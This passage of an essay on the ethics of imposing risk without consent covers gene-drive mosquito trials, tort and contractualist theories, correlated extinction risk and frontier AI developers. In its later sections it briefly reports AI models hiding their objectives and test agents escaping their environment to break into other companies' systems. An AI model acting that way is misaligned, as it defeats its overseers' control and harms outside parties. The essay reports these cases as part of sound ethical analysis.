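Researchers who release modified mosquitoes face a smaller version of this problem and have worked out in more detail whom to ask. Some projects release sterile males, whose effect soon ends because they leave no offspring. A gene drive passes a modification to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so a small release can spread it through a wild population. According to WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021), nobody had yet tested gene-drive mosquitoes in the field. *Malaria control*, a SciDev.Net explainer from November 2026, describes the research as nearing Africa and raises the question of who controls its risks and rules.

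The first edition of the WHO guidance, published in 2014, distinguished three kinds of permission: individual informed consent where relevant, "community authorization" and government permission (Singh 2019, *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*). The guidance did not require a person's individual consent just because they lived near a release.

*Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes* (Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues, 2017) argues that researchers need a person's consent to take their blood, question them for a study, or use their home as a recorded collection point, but not to release mosquitoes nearby, because the release isn't directed at any individual. Most trials release males, which don't bite.

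This is a reasonable account of who counts as a research subject, but it does not settle who has a claim against being put at risk. Bessie Stone was not a cricketer, and nobody aimed a ball at her, but she still had a claim to reasonable care from the club. The point that males don't bite is also weaker for gene drives, because the modification can pass to female descendants, which do.

Even permission sought from individuals can leave out some of the people affected. For data that identify a house but no particular person in it, the 2014 guidance recommended consent from the head of the household over consent from everyone living there. Singh traces this idea to the *paterfamilias*, the senior man who ruled a Roman family. One adult can plausibly let a researcher hang a trap in the kitchen, but he could not agree to a blood test for his adult sister, for which the guidance requires individual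 consent.

"Community authorization" is supposed to let people living at a trial site give or withhold agreement. In 2016 voters in Monroe County, Florida, considered a proposal to release genetically modified mosquitoes, which carried no gene drive, in the suburb of Key Haven. Some residents had put up "No Consent" signs. Kolopack and colleagues report that almost 170,000 people signed a petition claiming, among other things, that the release went against locals' wishes. The county had about 80,000 inhabitants, so most of the signatories must have lived elsewhere.

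Voters across the county supported the trial of modified mosquitoes, but those in Key Haven rejected it. Whether the community had consented depended on whether the relevant community was the county or Key Haven. The conflicting votes stalled the decision. In 2021 the company Oxitec released modified mosquitoes at other sites in the Florida Keys.

*Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021) describes a workshop where African researchers and their partners discussed the same difficulty. Target Malaria, a project developing gene-drive mosquitoes, helped organise it. Participants preferred the term "community agreement" to "consent" because "consent" suggested individual rights. They defined community agreement as permission for research to proceed on negotiated conditions, with the informed approval of "all relevant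 stakeholders". This approval must come from groups or their representatives, because the participants accepted that people in an agreeing community might be unable to opt out. Requiring approval from every person would bring back the individual veto.

The participants wanted communities to help draw their own boundaries and choose who speaks for them. They warned that relying on recognised leaders could leave out women, ethnic minorities and people with disabilities. Opponents of a release should have a way to object, and researchers should agree on the procedure with the community in advance, so that opponents can at least accept how the decision was reached. These are good safeguards and make researchers more likely to hear a serious objection in time, but an opponent who accepts the procedure still hasn't agreed to the release.

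Permission from one level of authority also does not guarantee permission from another. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's military government ordered Target Malaria to stop work there, shortly after the project released genetically modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. A government can forbid a trial that a village wants, and it can presumably also license one that a village opposes.

WHO points out that leaving things as they are also does harm, because malaria continues to kill people and damage economies. A village that refuses a release may leave its neighbours exposed to a disease that the release could have reduced. This may be a strong argument for going ahead, but it is about benefits and risks, and it does not mean that the people who refused have consented.

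Mosquitoes with gene drives could also cross from a village that agreed into one that did not. The workshop's participants suggested that people in the wider monitoring area might agree through local authorities, but left open what should happen if several affected communities disagreed. They also thought communities should have repeated chances to change or end an agreement. Ending an agreement is effective after a release of sterile males, because the modified insects soon die out. After a gene-drive release, a village could stop researchers from releasing more mosquitoes, but it could not remove those already breeding in the wild.

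## When risk to outsiders is permissible without their consent

A woman who drives to work passes hundreds of people who never agreed to the risk she poses to them. Her brakes could fail and she could kill one of them, but if each of them had a veto, nobody could drive. Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that an absolute right against being put at risk would make human society impossible. Some risk to outsiders must therefore be justified by something other than their consent.

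In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick considered whether people could have a claim against large risks but not small ones, and could not find a principled place to draw the line. On the theory of rights he was defending, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If no harm is too small to count, it is hard to see why some probabilities of harm should be too small to count.

Hansson reports that the most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that hardly anyone proposes more than 1 in 10,000. These figures describe what people tend to accept, but they don't explain why anyone should have to accept such a risk. Such a limit would also make no distinction between a careful driver and a man who fires a rifle across a park for fun, if each was equally unlikely to kill someone.

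### Risks that people impose on one another

A driver who endangers other people might say that they endanger her too. In *An Anatomy of Values* (1970), the legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested that people who live together share a pool of risk. Each person may draw on the pool, by exposing others to some danger, to pursue sufficiently serious ends. Someone who drives to work takes about as much from the pool as her neighbours do, but if she drives drunk she takes more than her share.

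Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, used a similar idea, which he called reciprocity, to explain who must pay for accidents. People must bear losses from risks they all impose on one another to roughly the same degree. But someone who has no excuse for creating a risk greater than the victim's and different in kind must pay for the harm. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other equally, so a pilot who hits another plane is liable only if he was negligent. People on the ground do not endanger planes, so the owner of a plane that falls on a house must pay even if nobody was careless.

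Reciprocity also explains some older cases. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a man's new reservoir broke through an old shaft and flooded his neighbour's mine. He had to pay, although he had not been careless himself. The legal scholar George Fletcher thinks the reservoir's owner would not have been liable in textile country, where many mill owners had reservoirs that could flood one another. In a Minnesota case from 1910, a captain kept his ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. Staying there was reasonable, but the ship's owner still had to pay because the dock posed no similar danger to the ship.

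These cases settle who pays for the harm, which is a separate question from whether the act was permissible. The captain was allowed to stay at the dock, and airlines may fly over houses, so a risk can be permissible without being reciprocal. Reciprocity is also not always enough to make a risk permissible. Two neighbours who keep dynamite in their cellars endanger each other equally, but a third who keeps none has good reason to object.

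Reciprocity also does little to justify the risk that traffic imposes on a child or an elderly man who never drives, since neither poses much danger to motorists. They may have a different reason to accept this risk, because they depend on roads for food and ambulances.

### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks when other considerations can override it. He argues that it isn't enough for the total benefit to exceed the total risk. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 rather than 10. But a rational manager might refuse to send him because it would be unfair to the repairman.

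At the other extreme, requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it would forbid most driving, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's trip to the cinema. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. You may endanger me by driving if I may do the same to you. The risks can also differ in kind. For example, I may live beside a factory that makes your medicine while you live beside one that makes my paint.

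An exchange can benefit everyone and still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the other class lives in safety and comfort. To rule this out, he concludes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

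This test covers the elderly man who doesn't drive. It requires less than the fair play principle does, because he need not have accepted the benefits of traffic, only received a fair share of them. But the result depends heavily on what counts as the system. A company could group its new chemical plant with vaccines, clean water and everything else that industry has provided, and argue that the whole package benefits the plant's neighbors. The neighbors should be able to reply that the package would be better for them without this plant, or with a safer one.

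### Paying for the harm

If an activity doesn't benefit the people it endangers, perhaps those running it can pay them. Nozick discussed allowing people to cross others' boundaries without consent if they paid full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the act had not happened. This works fairly well for a broken window. It also gives whoever created the risk a reason to take care.

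Nozick saw that fear was a problem for a system that let anyone assault anyone else and pay afterwards. People would live in dread of an attack even if they were sure of getting the money. An attacker might compensate his victim for that dread, but not everyone else who had been afraid. Death is a more obvious problem, since no payment can compensate the person killed.

Compensation also does not excuse every way of causing a repairable injury. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, imagines a rule that lets people load five of a revolver's six chambers, aim at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger once, and pay for any wound. The rule would be wrong even if the payment made up for the injury, because it treats other people's bodies as available at a price.

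The timing of the payment matters too. In an example Endörfer takes from the philosopher Rahul Kumar, an Amish farmer named Jeb, who never flies, loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. He is one of ten million people who live under flight paths, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury, so about ten will be hurt. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person who is hurt, assumed to be full compensation, or 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk. Either scheme costs about $5 million and has an expected value of 50 cents to each person. But it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he has already had his 50 cents.

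### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists, who think an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, disagree about Jeb's case. On the *ex ante* view, the strength of his complaint against air travel depends on the harm of losing an arm, discounted by the small chance that he will lose one. Someone will almost certainly lose an arm, and on the *ex post* view that person's complaint counts in full, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

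Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example that Rüger (2018) discusses in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves all of them but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die. On the ex post view, a child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, so doctors should use the first vaccine.

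Frick chooses the second vaccine because it is better for each child considered alone. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the first. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell every family that they did what was best for their child. Frick rejects a third vaccine that was certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names the doctors knew, because they could not say the same to those children's families.

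Rüger objects with a case in which doctors have tested the children and know that a vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but have lost the names. Each child again seems to have a 99.9 percent chance, so Frick has to permit this vaccine while forbidding the same one if the records are found. Rüger finds it implausible that lost records could matter so much. The objection is good, though T. M. Scanlon, who developed this form of contractualism, has moved away from his earlier ex post view and credits Frick's work.

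Critics usually object that the ex post view forbids too much, because almost any useful activity will eventually kill someone if enough people do it. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), Aaron James recommends the ex ante version. His example is letting ambulances break traffic rules, which puts everybody at slightly greater risk but is acceptable because each person may need an ambulance one day.

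Endörfer replies that the ex post view can permit ambulances too if they save more lives than they take. It can also permit air travel if airlines fully compensate the people they injure. He accepts that planes perhaps should not fly over homes if debris would kill people and the passengers have much less at stake.

Frick's argument is convincing for the children because the risk and the benefit go to the same child. It does not apply to Jeb, who gets only the risk. An ex ante theorist can still say that his risk is tiny and that passengers would lose a lot without air travel, but not that flying was in his interest. Kumar therefore seems right to make permission for air travel depend on due care and on compensation for anyone who is hurt. But as Endörfer argues, ex ante theorists have trouble explaining why the compensation should come after the harm.

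### When everyone may die together

All these theories focus on what a risk means for each person more than on how people's fates are connected. Suppose a project gives each of 8 billion people a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. If the risks are independent, so that one death makes no other more likely, about 800,000 people will die. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies, and otherwise no one does. Many cases lie in between, such as a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that kills a random 1 percent of humanity.

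| How the risks are connected | What would happen | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---:|
| Independent | Between 797,000 and 803,000 people die, almost certainly | 800,000 |
| Partly correlated | A 1 in 100 chance that 80 million people die, and otherwise nobody | 800,000 |
| Perfectly correlated | A 1 in 10,000 chance that all 8 billion die, and otherwise nobody | 800,000 |

Each person's chance of dying is the same in every row, so a theory based only on that chance gives the same result for every row. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) makes this point about measures of fairness based on individual survival chances, which stay the same however the deaths are correlated. Frick assumes that his vaccine works independently for each child, but his argument would equally support a vaccine with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all million children. Reciprocity and cost-benefit calculations that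 only add up expected deaths also fail to distinguish the rows.

The ex post view does distinguish independent risks from perfectly correlated ones. If the risks are independent, some people will certainly die, and their complaints count in full. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 99.99 percent chance that nobody will die. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only when it is close to certain that at least one person will suffer it, and allows that contractualists might discount less likely harms. Surprisingly, his version could therefore be more lenient towards a risk of human extinction than towards the certain loss of 800,000 people.

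This result has some appeal, because if everyone benefits from the project and everyone lives or dies together, nobody survives at the expense of those who die. A mother of two might even prefer the correlated risk for her family's sake. If the risks are independent, there is about a 3 in 10,000 chance that at least one of the three will die, probably leaving the others to grieve, whereas if they are perfectly correlated, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all three will die.

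But extinction would also destroy things that survive even a very large number of separate deaths. After 800,000 deaths, other people could raise the orphans and finish the work of those who died. Extinction would leave nobody to do this, and there would be no future generations. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing them amounts to an expected loss of a trillion lives. Häggström takes such figures seriously but now thinks they are unnecessary, since the people alive today are reason enough to avoid the risk.

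One can also give large disasters extra weight without counting future people. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance of a global catastrophe. Most people would ignore a risk of that size to themselves, but with 8 billion people alive, it amounts to 160 expected deaths. The paper argues that even an expected toll of one death would not prove such a risk negligible, because a risk-averse society should treat the loss of *N* lives as at least *N* times as bad as the loss of one.

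Correlated risks are also harder to manage by averages. Hansson points out that if compulsory seat belts reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, they will in fact save about 100 people a year, because chance evens out over many accidents. Chance cannot even out over a single nuclear war. If risks are independent, officials can count the first few thousand deaths and stop the project, but if they are perfectly correlated, there will probably be no deaths to warn officials before everyone dies.

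For the same reason, a probability such as 1 in 10,000 is much less certain for a unique disaster than for road accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts failure rates known from long experience with experts' estimates for new components. It also calls our limited knowledge of unique complex systems, such as the climate, a major problem.

People may also underrate dangers they share. *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2026) describes an experiment in which people would pay less to remove a catastrophic loss when they shared the risk with others than when they faced it alone, though the probabilities and outcomes were the same. The experiment does not show which amount was right, but it gives a reason not to treat public calm about a shared risk as evidence that the risk is small.

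### Whether this is cost-benefit analysis under another name

In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012), Barbara Fried doubts that theories that rule out trading one person's losses against other people's gains can deal with ordinary risk. Such theories must forbid bridges, routine operations and vaccines if they prohibit whatever will eventually kill someone, but they permit almost everything if they prohibit only acts that are certain to harm somebody identifiable in advance. In practice, she argues, their defenders ask for "reasonable" care and then decide what is reasonable by weighing losses against gains. Charles Fried did much the same in 1978, writing that whether a risk is undue depends on the good to be achieved and on how likely and serious the harm is.

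She also thinks many of these writers confuse forbidding an activity with making someone pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a new vaccine against AIDS saves thousands of people and kills one. A court could order the manufacturer to compensate the victim's family without implying that the manufacturer should have kept the vaccine off the market. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses Fletcher's account of compensation to decide which risks to ban.

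She is right that nobody can decide how often to inspect a plane without comparing the cost of inspections with the injuries they would prevent. But she defines cost-benefit reasoning very broadly, and admits that it is unconventional to include methods that give extra weight to a fair distribution. She also accepts that contractualism could justify choosing a method that takes into account who bears the risk.

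Such a method can give different answers from simply adding up benefits and harms. Hansson gives the example of a Swedish factory that leaves its neighbours with all the damage and little of the benefit. Simple addition would permit the factory if the country gains overall, but Hansson's test would permit it only if the neighbours get a fair share of the benefit. One can use totals to decide how clean the factory should be and still require a justification that each neighbour could accept.

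The extinction example supports part of Barbara Fried's case, because assessing each person's prospects separately leaves out what people would lose together. But adding up expected deaths leaves this out too.

### Imposing a risk and gambling with other people's lives

An air ambulance flies over a village on its way to a hospital. Two pilots race over the same village at rooftop height for a £10,000 bet. Suppose the ambulance flight and the race each give every villager a one in a million chance of dying. The villagers consented to neither risk, but the racing pilots wrong them and the ambulance crew probably does not.

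The size of the risk can't explain this difference, because it is the same for both flights. Size still matters, since saving an ambulance patient a few minutes could not justify a 1 in 100 chance of killing each villager. People have to judge the risk to the whole group as well as to each person, or they will overlook the danger of everyone dying together.

The ambulance's risk to the villagers is easier to justify than the pilots' because the villagers share in the benefits and the risk is reciprocal. Any villager may need an ambulance someday, and will then expose other villages to the same small risk. Only the pilots can gain from their bet. They are also risking their own lives, but each pilot can consent only to the risk to himself.

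The race was also unnecessary, because the pilots could have held it over the sea. Endörfer cites an argument by Yunmeng Cai that people can reasonably reject a risk if a less risky option offers a similar benefit. The ambulance crew has to meet this standard too, so it should take another route if that route is safer and just as quick.

Neither flight gives the villagers much chance to get out of the way. Insurance can pay to repair a roof, but it can't bring back anyone who is killed. When people can neither avoid a harm nor recover from it, whoever creates the risk needs a stronger reason and should take more care.

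A risk can lack some of these features and still be permissible. Bessie Stone posed no danger to the cricketers who endangered her, but the danger to her was extremely small. A larger risk would have needed stronger justification.

Finally, someone has to be accountable to the people at risk. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends asking who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decision, and looking for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. In the race, the pilots decide and may profit, while the villagers are only exposed. An ambulance service can be required to publish its safety record, and a regulator can ground it after a crash. But nobody could investigate or punish anyone after a disaster that killed everybody, so people exposed to such a risk need someone with the power to stop the activity beforehand.

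## Frontier AI developers and the public

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They compete much as other firms do, but some of their leaders think the technology could kill everyone. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The two pilots who raced over a village for a bet gave each villager a one in a million chance of dying, and even Amodei's lower figure is 100,000 times as high.

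### Who has joined what

The companies are the clearest participants. Each entered the market knowing that rivals would try to win its customers and hire its researchers. If one goes bankrupt because another built a better model, its owners can't fairly complain. But the companies can't accept risks on behalf of people outside the industry, just as a street racer who accepts the danger his rival poses to him can't accept it for an oncoming motorist.

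Investors have also joined knowingly. An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must first publish a prospectus describing what could go wrong. Anthropic's, which became public in October 2026, has about 94 pages of such warnings, including one about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a market strategist who says that such warnings let people decide whether to take part. Many investors took part on 19 November, when the company raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

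Anthropic's prospectus does much less for the public than for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that it covers harms to other people only as possible costs to Anthropic. He suggests that the company publish a second document about the risks to the public. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report on how it has served those its conduct materially affects. A second document would help people protect themselves and object, but it wouldn't make them participants, because consent requires choosing to take part as well as knowing the risks.

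The companies' staff know more about the dangers than almost anyone, and they can resign. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that a colleague then estimated the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent.

A boxer who retires on his stool can't be hit again, but someone who leaves a frontier AI developer is still exposed to the danger it creates. A shareholder who sells her shares ends her financial risk, and a researcher who resigns stops contributing to the work, but both would still die in a disaster that killed everyone.

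More than a billion people use AI systems, but billions more do not, including babies, people without internet access and people who refuse to.

### The charge against the developers

Häggström begins with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that is lifting to let a ship through. The driver asks a passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, and the passenger says no.

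Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He sees three differences. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Much more is at stake, since a useful model is worth far more than five minutes and a disaster could kill eight billion people rather than four. And the driver asked his passengers, whereas Altman had asked hardly anyone.

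Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason than the driver to hold back. The first two could also help Altman's case if the risk is tiny and the benefits are huge. But large benefits don't explain why he shouldn't have to ask. Häggström wants democratic consent rather than a veto for each person. He thinks the companies would need that consent even if nobody died, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market and change society as a whole.

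A few people have taken a risk on behalf of everyone before. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists studied whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They concluded that this was very unlikely, though they wanted more research, and the test went ahead. Häggström finds a similar passage in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, and it also called for more research but released the model.

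In February 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being on earth, which he called "a total dereliction of duty" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). On Russell's account, the companies are endangering everyone else as well as themselves, unlike the three men who played roulette in a Boston rooming house, each of whom pointed the gun at his own head.

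In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially every cognitive task. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports more than 133,000 signatories.

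The statement would require public buy-in before anyone built superintelligence, even if scientists agreed that it would harm nobody. *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines roughly as AI that can match the median human at any cognitive task. Lazar and Pascal complain that public debate has been about guardrails for the technology, when people should first decide whether they want it at all.

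### How large the risk is

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Assuming that governments and companies took no additional precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. They put the chance at 21.5 percent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and at 12 percent for the same systems if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

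In this survey, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage that is harder to measure. A single bad hurricane can cost over $100 billion, so the 18 figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction. They also can't be added together, because one event could cause several of the harms.

Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate from a forecasting tournament of roughly a 3 percent risk of extinction from AI this century. Spread evenly over 75 years, that is about 4 in 10,000 a year. Hansson found that hardly anyone would treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as negligible, so even a risk far below Amodei's forecast needs a justification.

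The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that people state the highest chance of extinction they would accept for the sake of AI, which he calls their Faust parameter. His own is 2 percent, partly because he hopes AI would save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release has a probability *p* of destroying humanity and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* releases does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2 percent, that chance reaches about 18 percent after ten releases.

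| Releases | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 86.7% |

The cumulative chance passes one half at the 35th release. If five companies released seven models each, each could say its own models carried only a 13 percent risk. Keeping the total risk for all 35 at 2 percent would require a risk of only about 1 in 1,700 per release.

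The calculation assumes that each release is a separate risk. Suppose the 2 percent instead reflects doubt about a single question, such as whether a training method that all the companies use eventually produces AI that turns against people. Then 35 releases might be hardly more dangerous than one. But later models are more capable than earlier ones, so surviving a weak model is poor evidence that people will survive a strong one.

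### Benefits for everyone

The developers' most attractive reply is that AI will do a great deal of good. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalls an earlier essay in which he predicted enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development. This reply has some force for outsiders, because a new cure could save someone who has never used a chatbot.

Hansson's test requires that a risk be part of a fair system that works to each person's advantage. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone soon and otherwise gives each person five more years of life. A man of 80 who expects to live another 8 years would gain from this gamble, since a 90 percent chance of living 13 years averages 11.7. A woman of 20 who expects another 65 years would lose two years, since a 90 percent chance of living 70 averages 63. If the risk were 2 percent, both would gain. Large benefits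 can therefore justify a risk to some people and not to others, and they can justify a smaller risk to more people.

The example also gives everyone the same benefit, which may be too generous to the companies. Anthropic's own prospectus says that AI could concentrate wealth and power within and between countries. Someone in a poor country might face the same risk of extinction as everyone else but get little of the new medicine.

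People can also reasonably reject a risk if a safer option offers a similar benefit. Many supporters of the superintelligence statement want AI tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. If such tools could produce most of the cures, those cures would be a poor reason to build something much more dangerous. If the cures required superintelligence, the case for taking some risk would be stronger, but the companies would still have to explain why they couldn't wait until it was safer.

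### If they stop, someone worse will build it

The developers also argue that the technology is coming whatever they do. Amodei calls the transition to powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable", and Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". Some add that it matters who builds it first. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a fierce attack on the companies, quotes Amodei as saying that AI should help democracies resist autocracies.

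Applbaum distinguishes between arguments from no difference and arguments from self-defeat. A company that says only that someone else would build the same thing is making the first kind of argument, and its defence is no better than that of a pickpocket who points to a rival reaching for the same wallet. A company that says a rival would expose people to a worse risk is making the second kind, which is much better. It is claiming that an outsider is safer because the company is competing, and that could justify its conduct to her even though she never agreed to anything.

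A company that relies on the self-defeat argument has to show that it makes people safer. Suppose a careless company, working alone, has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a careful company enters the race and wins, the chance falls to 6 percent. But its entry makes the careless company hurry, so if the careless company wins, the chance is 12 percent. The overall risk is 9 percent if each is equally likely to win, but 10.5 percent if the careful company has only a one in four chance. The careful company's entry makes people safer only if its chance of winning is better than one in three.

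The industry's history suggests that this effect occurs in practice. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. According to Häggström, OpenAI grew out of a similar ideal combined with distrust of DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later led to Anthropic and xAI. Each new company added a competitor. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*, remarks that the heads of the four big American AI companies all say the technology is so dangerous that they alone must build it. They can't all be the safest, although several could be safer than whoever would replace them.

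Outsiders cannot easily judge which AI company is the careful one. Anthropic says its work reduces the dangers of AI, but it warns in its prospectus that models might develop too fast for it to adopt adequate safety measures. It also warns that it may become less able to measure whether models behave as intended, because they have become better at hiding their objectives. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these risks, but the disclosures weaken any assurance that people are safer with Anthropic developing AI than with another company doing so.

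The argument from self-defeat also fails if all the companies could stop together. Russell believes the heads of the main companies want to "disarm" but can't do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if nobody competed. Häggström thinks such incentives explain the companies' behaviour without excusing it.

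A company that sincerely relies on this defence should therefore support rules that would also bind its rivals. Some people in the industry do. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favoured both voluntary steps to slow development and binding rules that might apply to every company. A company that opposed workable rules of this kind would be helping to create the situation it cites as its justification.

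Defenders of the race often reply that binding American companies would leave China free to go ahead. If China's government would build the same systems less carefully, this is a serious objection to stopping alone, but a much weaker one to a joint agreement. Häggström thinks Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world. Lazar and Pascal point to human cloning as a technology that people have chosen not to pursue, although AI offers governments more money and military power than cloning did.

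Rivals who push one another to go faster may also share responsibility for the result, as Kevin Hart did when the man he was racing killed Glen Jacofsky. AI companies have not agreed to race as Hart did, and most would say that competition forces them to race. But if a company releases a model early and this causes a rival to cut its safety tests, the company can hardly say it had nothing to do with the rival's accident.

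### Whether using AI is consenting to it

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has accepted the chance of a bad dinner, but it's much harder to argue that she has accepted a chance of human extinction. Her consent covers the use of one product. She may not know that the company that makes it plans to build AGI, or she may know and hate the plan. She may also use the product only because her employer requires it or because she fears falling behind her colleagues.

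A user whose subscription helps pay for the next, more dangerous model may bear a little responsibility for it, but that doesn't mean she has waived her own claims against the company, let alone her neighbour's. Even a user who has read every safety report and wants superintelligence as soon as possible can accept the risk only for herself.

An appeal to fairness doesn't help the companies much more. A user who enjoys a chatbot might owe its makers the subscription fee and have to put up with occasional errors. But chatbot use isn't a shared practice with a known rule that lets a company risk people's lives, so using a chatbot can't commit anyone to such a rule.

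The argument fails completely for models that companies keep internal. A company has to run a model to test it, so some of the danger comes before any customer can choose whether to use it. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. It warns that misbehaviour inside the company could introduce weaknesses into future models. Internal models can also affect people outside the company. Common Dreams published an account of an OpenAI evaluation in which AI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into several other companies' systems.

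People outside an AI developer can't consent to a risk from a model they have never heard of. Anthropic asks, on the page introducing its research institute, who should be told if AI systems begin to improve themselves. If that question is still open, the public can't already have agreed to what might happen next.

Sherwood News reported that Amodei, in his earlier essay, worried that some people might opt out of AI's benefits but didn't think it "ethically okay to coerce people" into accepting them. A person can refuse AI-designed drugs, but she can't opt out of a catastrophe. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) makes a related complaint that people who live inside the AI companies' ecosystems have "no exit and no voice".

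### What polls can show

The Future of Life Institute released an American poll with its statement. In the poll, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent supported robust regulation, and only 5 percent supported the existing state of unregulated development (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

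The institute campaigns for a ban, and Tegmark, its president, overstated the result when he said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That number seems to include everyone who did not choose the option that 5 percent chose, and some of them may have been undecided or have wanted fast development with a few rules. The 64 percent figure is better evidence of how many want to wait. A 2026 Pew survey cited by Truthdig found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. This supports the view that many Americans are uneasy, but the survey covered AI in daily life, not extinction.

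These polls count against the claim that the public has silently agreed, or would agree if asked. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, says that AI developers never asked humanity, and that when the institute did, people found the plan unacceptable. But the institute polled Americans, who make up about 4 percent of humanity.

Even if 80 percent of Americans had told pollsters that they were happy for companies to build superintelligence, the polls would not have authorised the companies to do it. People who answer a survey are giving an opinion, usually without studying the subject, and don't expect to lose any rights by it. Their answers also depend on how the pollster words the question, and may change next month. Even if all of the 80 percent meant to accept the risk, they could not accept it for the other 20 percent.

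The same limits apply to opinion against AI. A hostile poll gives legislators a reason to take up the question and decide it properly, but it doesn't have the force of law or make a safe and useful product wrong to sell.

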